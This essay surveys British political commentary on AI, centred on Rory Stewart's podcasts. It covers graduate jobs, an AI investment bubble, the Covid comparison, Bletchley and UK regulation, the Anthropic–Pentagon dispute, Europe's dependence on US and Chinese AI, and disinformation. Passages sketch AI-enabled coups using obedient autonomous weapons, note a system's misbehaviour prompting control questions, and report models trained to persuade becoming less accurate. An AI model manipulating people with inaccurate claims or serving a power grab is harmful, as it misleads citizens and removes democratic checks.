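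In Britain, too, the Financial Times' *The graduate 'jobpocalypse'* attributes the shortage of graduate jobs to a mix of AI, political instability and economic uncertainty. Digital Watch's *UK minister signals interest in universal basic income* cites research from early 2026 showing that Britain was losing more jobs than it was creating. Morgan Stanley, which did the research, surveyed firms that already used AI, which reported a net job loss of 8 per cent over a year. These firms are not typical, so the figure doesn't describe the whole economy.

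So far the evidence favours Narayanan on the speed of change in the economy as a whole, though not on how quickly the technology itself would improve. But the law-firm argument only requires firms to hire fewer beginners, which can happen without mass unemployment. No existing employee loses a job, and the change barely shows in the national figures for years.

### A real technology can still be a bubble

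Investors can be right about a technology and still lose money. British railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850, while the network more than doubled in length. In the Capitalisn't episode *What Everyone’s Getting Wrong About AI, with Arvind Narayanan*, the hosts compared AI with railways, electricity and the internet companies of the 1990s. Narayanan argued that commercial incentives push hype beyond what the technology can deliver.

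The AI companies do have customers. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. But the news agency Xinhua reported in November that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, took in $115.8 billion in a single quarter. That is more than the two leading developers together earn in a year. The difference is not simply a loss, because Google, Meta and others use Nvidia's chips in profitable businesses of their own. Still, much of the spending makes sense only if sales of AI keep growing very quickly. Investors seem to expect that they will. A podcast from ICAEW, the English accountants' institute, put the valuations of the top AI firms at close to a trillion dollars as they prepared to go public.

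A crash would probably leave less useful infrastructure behind than the railway crash did. Track from the 1840s can still carry trains, but most of today's chips will be obsolete within a few years. A crash would not necessarily save junior lawyers' jobs either. Law firms could still replace them with the models, perhaps more cheaply, just as the internet kept replacing travel agents after the crash of 2000.

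### Who gains, and what to do for the losers

The law-firm argument, whoever made it, is the series' clearest account of winners and losers. Partners keep their fees and pay fewer salaries, at least until clients notice and demand lower prices. Graduates compete for fewer places, and those whose families already know a partner may have an even bigger advantage than now. Workers can also lose out without becoming unemployed. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call-centre workers who moved on found other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

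Stewart and Campbell discussed in September 2026 who benefits from AI, but Stewart does not appear to have proposed his own remedy for the job losses it causes. Jason Stockwood, Britain's investment minister, has been more specific. Fortune (2026) reported that he fears AI will further enrich "a really small cohort of super-wealthy elites" who control the capital and the technology. He wants displaced workers to retrain, and has floated a tax on technology companies to fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

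Paying each of Britain's roughly 55 million adults £100 a week would cost about £286 billion a year, around a fifth of all public spending, before any savings on existing benefits. Many of the companies with the largest profits to tax are American.

The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards doubts that AI will cause mass joblessness, but thinks the United States should prepare for it anyway. In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, she recommends better unemployment insurance and healthcare, help for people who need to move to find work, and a higher tax on large inheritances. These measures are cheaper than a basic income and would be useful even if mass joblessness never came. But American unemployment insurance generally pays people who have lost a job, so it would do little for a graduate who can't find a first one.

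## What governments can and should do about AI

Retraining schemes, new taxes and better unemployment insurance all require a government to notice a problem early and act in time. In November 2025 Stewart and Campbell discussed the British government's failure to do either in the Covid pandemic, and considered whether it would do better with AI.

### The pandemic comparison

In early 2020, while running for mayor of London, Stewart was one of the first public figures to call for a nationwide lockdown, according to the Institute for Government's *Rt Hon Rory Stewart*. The government ordered one on 23 March. He told the BBC's *Newsnight* in October 2021 that his treatment had been "unbelievably hostile". Goodwin reported in *The Health Secretary told me to stop calling for face masks* (2021) that Stewart said critics had called him a "hysterical populist" and the government had asked him to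 stop recommending masks in public.

He returned to the subject in The Rest Is Politics' *Rory Stewart* (2025), released the day after the official Covid inquiry published its report on political decisions. In the episode description, the producers assumed that Boris Johnson's government had tried to suppress early warnings, and that groupthink and optimism bias had crippled its response. They asked, as an open question, whether British government was "structurally too slow" for AI.

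"Suppress" is a strong word for what Stewart described in 2021. At the time of the events, officials doubted that masks helped the general public, and hospitals were short of them, so a minister had reasonable grounds to ask a former colleague to stop. But the government made masks compulsory on public transport in England in June 2020, and the rest of the diagnosis has good support. In 2021, two parliamentary committees blamed the delay in locking down on groupthink, in which members of a close group stop questioning an assumption they share. Ministers also showed optimism bias, the habit of expecting one's own case to turn out better than the evidence suggests, when they saw what was happening in Italy in February 2020 and thought they had more time.

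They had very little time because infections were doubling about every three or four days. A week's delay therefore meant roughly four times as many infections. The inquiry cited modelling which suggested that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave.

AI develops more slowly than an epidemic, but a good deal faster than legislation. The government published its plans for what became the Online Safety Act in April 2019, and Parliament passed the Act 54 months later. METR, an American group that measures AI abilities, found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the length of software task an AI agent could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Over 54 months, that rate multiplies the length by

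2^(54/7) ≈ 210.

If ministers had started drafting a law when AI agents could manage one-minute tasks, agents would have been managing three-and-a-half-hour tasks by the time it passed. Progress has since sped up.

Stewart and Campbell were right to worry about speed, but the comparison with Covid is weaker on the powers a government would need. In 2020 ministers could use an existing public health law to order people in England to stay at home, and the police could enforce the order. The companies that build the most advanced AI are mostly in California and China. A British minister can't shut a laboratory in San Francisco, and much of the information the minister would need about its models belongs to the company. AI companies also promise jobs and investment to governments that treat them well, whereas nobody made money from the spread of the virus itself.

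Ministers also had better evidence about Covid in 2020 than they have about AI. Those who doubted the forecasts could look at the hospitals of Lombardy, but no country has yet had an AI catastrophe to learn from. Experts also disagree about the risk, so a minister who ignores Yoshua Bengio's warnings can quote Arvind Narayanan, who is more sceptical. Alarmed experts can suffer from groupthink too, especially when many of those who advise governments on AI risk know each other and have worked for the same few organisations.

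The British state also moved quickly in one case during the pandemic. In the spring of 2020 the government set up a Vaccine Taskforce under Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, with its own budget and freedom from the usual procedures. Britain began giving an approved vaccine that December. Rishi Sunak's government copied the model in 2023, when it gave £100 million to an AI taskforce under another investor, Ian Hogarth. This suggests that the British state is slow by habit but can move quickly when a prime minister wants it to.

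### Bletchley and British regulation

Sunak's taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, which Clifford had helped prepare. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there. They agreed that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and promised to cooperate on understanding the risks. The declaration was not binding and set no limits on what anyone could build.

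On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with the leading companies, including Suleyman's Inflection, that governments should help test new models before release. Britain also commissioned Bengio to lead an international report on the science of AI safety.

Before the summit, the Institute for Government credited Sunak with attempting global leadership but called the event "a bold gamble". Afterwards, the Financial Times said he had played chat show host to Elon Musk, who told him AI would make all jobs obsolete. The newspaper's podcast that week also discussed what the Covid inquiry had revealed about the shortcomings of the British state. It was fair to discuss the two together, because the summit had shown that Britain could convene powerful people, while the inquiry was examining how badly it could govern.

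Getting China to sign was a diplomatic achievement, and the testing institute survived two changes of prime minister. International agreement did not last as well. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign the final declaration.

Stewart and Campbell's differences on regulation are hard to establish because the descriptions of their regular episodes present both men as answering the same questions. For example, a September 2026 description for The Rest Is Politics includes the question of what one system's misbehaviour revealed about "our ability to keep these systems under control", but attributes no answer to either host.

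In Britain, separate regulators still apply general rules on data protection, online safety, discrimination and consumer rights to AI. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that make the most powerful models, but by early 2026 Keir Starmer's government had not introduced a bill. The institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, tests many leading models, but the government gave it no legal power to demand a model or delay its release. It depends on companies to cooperate. They could stop, though they have mostly cooperated so far and have reason to, since the institute employs good researchers and finds faults that the developers would like to know about.

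Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, then broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was little more than three years old. In *Analogue Andy doesn’t get AI*, Ough (2026) writes that the department had produced Whitehall's best work on AI, and that Burnham had to be persuaded to put an AI minister in his cabinet. Ough says it took a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and "a stern letter" from the institute to get the prime minister's full attention. On 30 November, Burnham said it was "unbelievable how the salience of this issue has changed" in his four months in office.

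Ough is a hostile source, and some of what he reports about Burnham's lack of interest comes from unnamed people. But the reorganisation itself, in which the government moved officials just as they had begun to learn the subject, is a good example of the habit Stewart complained about in *Politics on the Edge*.

Parliament is no better equipped. Rusbridger, in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, compares this with 2008, when few MPs understood the financial products that had crashed the economy, and 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks showed how little they knew about mass surveillance. In both cases, almost all the experts worked for the organisations that needed supervision. He asked ChatGPT how many of the 650 MPs could properly question an AI company, and it suggested one, Allison Gardner, who has a doctorate in computational biology. This is a poor way to count, and MPs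 don't need doctorates to oversee hospitals or the army, but they do need independent advisers who can tell when an AI company is misleading them. The institute is the obvious place to find some.

### Who controls military AI

In January 2026 Stewart and Clifford spoke to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge who now runs the Carnegie Endowment, for The Rest Is Politics' *China vs USA*. The producers asked whether AI is really controlled by "governments, corporations, or no one at all". Within two months Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting over the same question, and Stewart and Clifford's episode on warfare came out during the dispute, on 5 March.

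Anthropic already supplied its Claude models for classified military work. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. The journalist Hayden Field summarised these on The Bulwark's podcast as some human oversight of autonomous killing systems and no mass surveillance of Americans.

In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military, not companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that current models were too unreliable to control fully autonomous weapons. He also thought surveillance law had fallen behind AI. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

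Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic an ultimatum. CSIS's *Inside Anthropic's Standoff with the Pentagon* describes two threats available to him. He could label the company a "supply chain risk", which would stop military contractors using its models in Pentagon work, or he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

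Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label the same day. Anthropic sued. A judge in San Francisco suspended the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington let a parallel designation stand while the case continued.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The contract terms it published allowed the military to use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said it had the same concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but relied on existing law, technical controls over its models and having its own staff involved. After criticism, it added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans.

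The two companies therefore disagreed less about which uses were wrong than about what should prevent them. Pentagon policy requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy does not require a person to approve each attack, and a later defence secretary could rewrite it. Anthropic wanted protection that would survive such a change.

There is a good democratic argument against Anthropic. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and an army can't easily plan around a supplier that may object in the middle of a war. This was a practical concern, because American aircraft had just attacked Iran when WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026) covered the dispute. But any supplier may decline to sell for a purpose it thinks dangerous, and the Pentagon could have bought from someone else without punishing Anthropic.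 Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Big Technology Podcast that the affair was "about personalities and politics masquerading as a policy dispute".

Two months later Stewart and Campbell interviewed William MacAskill, the philosopher who helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One question in the interview's description was what would happen if a single commander-in-chief controlled millions of autonomous weapons (Leading, 2026). Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A leader who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers, and soldiers may refuse. During the Moscow coup of August 1991, some units would not attack the Russian parliament. Machines that obey whoever controls them would remove this protection, and requiring a human to give the order would not restore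 it if that human is the one trying to seize power.

### Europe between America and China

For the warfare episode, The Rest Is Politics also asked whether Europe was "sleepwalking into American AI dependency". The Anthropic dispute is a reason to take that worry seriously. European governments had no say in it, though it would help decide the limits on models they also use, and by "lawful" the Pentagon meant lawful in the United States.

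Ukraine's army already relies on Starlink, Elon Musk's American satellite internet service, which it could not replace. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage for an attack near Crimea. In October 2026 The Rest Is Politics asked how much leverage this gave him over President Zelensky's war effort.

AI is easier to replace than a fleet of satellites, at least in principle. A government can download an open model, run it on its own computers and keep using it whatever the US government decides. But many of the best open models are Chinese, and a defence ministry would have to be sure that nobody had hidden a weakness in one. Mistral, in France, is the main European alternative. A less capable model may be fine for processing tax forms but dangerous for detecting cyberattacks, so European governments could reasonably pay for independence in some areas and accept dependence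 in others.

Much of the case for moving fast rests on competition between the US and China. For the MacAskill interview, Leading asked whether AI could give one of them 99 per cent of the world's economic and military power. If so, coming second would be a disaster, and neither country would want to slow down. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls "complete BS" the argument that China would keep running if America slowed, so America must run as fast as possible.

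If each government would still prefer to race even when sure the other had slowed down, a promise to slow down is worthless without some way to enforce it. If each would prefer to slow down too, they mainly need a way to check that the other has done so. Satellites can find large data centres, just as they can count missile silos, but they can't show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or doing something ordinary, such as recommending videos. Inspectors would need access to records or chips that both countries regard as secret.

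The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Esposito wrote in *When Guardrails Become the Stakes* (2026) that both had an interest in keeping dangerous models away from non-state groups, but doubted whether verifiable treaties would follow. In July, Stewart's podcast, The Rest Is Politics, discussed whether China was "quietly outsmarting" the US. For a country that is unlikely to win the AI race itself, treaty inspections matter more than which of the two is ahead.

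### AI, disinformation and democracy

Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*, discussed politics, AI and society in the second half of a two-part interview on Leading. Belshaw, in *Yuval Noah Harari on the post-truth revolutionary right*, highlighted his claim that the right has largely given up guarding tradition and left the job to an uncomfortable left. In a better-known argument, published in *The Economist* in April 2023, Harari argued that democracy is a conversation, and that people can't hold one if they don't know which speakers are machines. The first rule he would introduce is that an AI must disclose that it is an AI.

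In Stewart's account, public argument started to go wrong well before chatbots. Stewart (2023) argued in a lecture for Gresham College that the structures behind stagnation and polarisation were still in place. He wanted to revive the political centre by returning to Aristotle's three means of persuasion: logos (the reasoning in a speech), pathos (the feelings it stirs) and ethos (the character of the speaker). In Aristotle's scheme, an audience judges an argument partly by whether it trusts the speaker. A fake video of a politician exploits that trust, and a chatbot can be very persuasive without having any character to judge.

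So far, AI-generated fakes have damaged elections less than many people feared. In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), the Alan Turing Institute found only sixteen viral cases of AI-generated disinformation during Britain's general election that year, and no clear sign that they changed the result.

Conversation may matter more than video. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with nineteen language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive. The models persuaded people mostly by giving them large amounts of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

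These results complicate Stewart's remedy. Facts and reasons worked, as he would hope, but they did so even when some of the facts were wrong. A truthful politician would compete with a machine that can produce plausible claims faster than anyone can check them. Harari's disclosure rule would help people decide how much to trust the speaker, but it is hard to enforce against someone who runs an open model from abroad.

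### Stewart's recommendations

Stewart does not appear to have set out a programme for governing AI. He praised a book in which Suleyman and Bhaskar propose licensing, but that isn't the same as proposing it himself. Questions about military AI, European dependence and a treaty with China have come up on his podcasts, but no published answer is clearly his. However, he has for other reasons recommended several things that would affect how a government deals with AI.

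During the pandemic, Stewart wanted the government to act early, before the evidence was complete. The main objection is that acting too soon or too broadly can do harm. UnHerd notes that he was among the first to demand school closures as well as a lockdown, and attributes to him both an "authoritarian reflex" and a love of liberty. Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues estimated in 2023 that pupils across fifteen countries had lost about a third of a school year's learning during the pandemic.

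A simple calculation shows how the same choice might look for AI. Suppose that delaying a powerful model for a year would cost Britain £10 billion and that a catastrophe would cost it £10 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than

£10 billion ÷ £10 trillion = 0.001,

or a tenth of a percentage point. Many experts think the total risk is far larger than that. But a delay in Britain alone would barely change the risk if companies elsewhere released the model anyway, so early action on AI depends on allies in a way that closing schools did not.

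A better civil service, one of the reforms Stewart urges in *Politics on the Edge*, would clearly help Britain govern AI. His proposal to move decisions out of central government suits housing or social care, where local people know things that Whitehall doesn't, but no county council can test whether an advanced model could help make a biological weapon. Britain has few people with the skills to do this, and it would be a mistake to spread them across councils.

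Stewart also proposed a citizens' assembly during his 2019 leadership campaign, to break the deadlock over Brexit. In these assemblies, ordinary people chosen by lot hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. An assembly would suit the parts of AI policy that depend on values, such as whether a machine may decide a benefits claim or how much surveillance people will accept for safety. The main objection is delay. Ireland's assembly on abortion began work in late 2016, and the country did not vote until May 2018. If an assembly on AI took as long, companies would already have withdrawn the models its recommendations covered.
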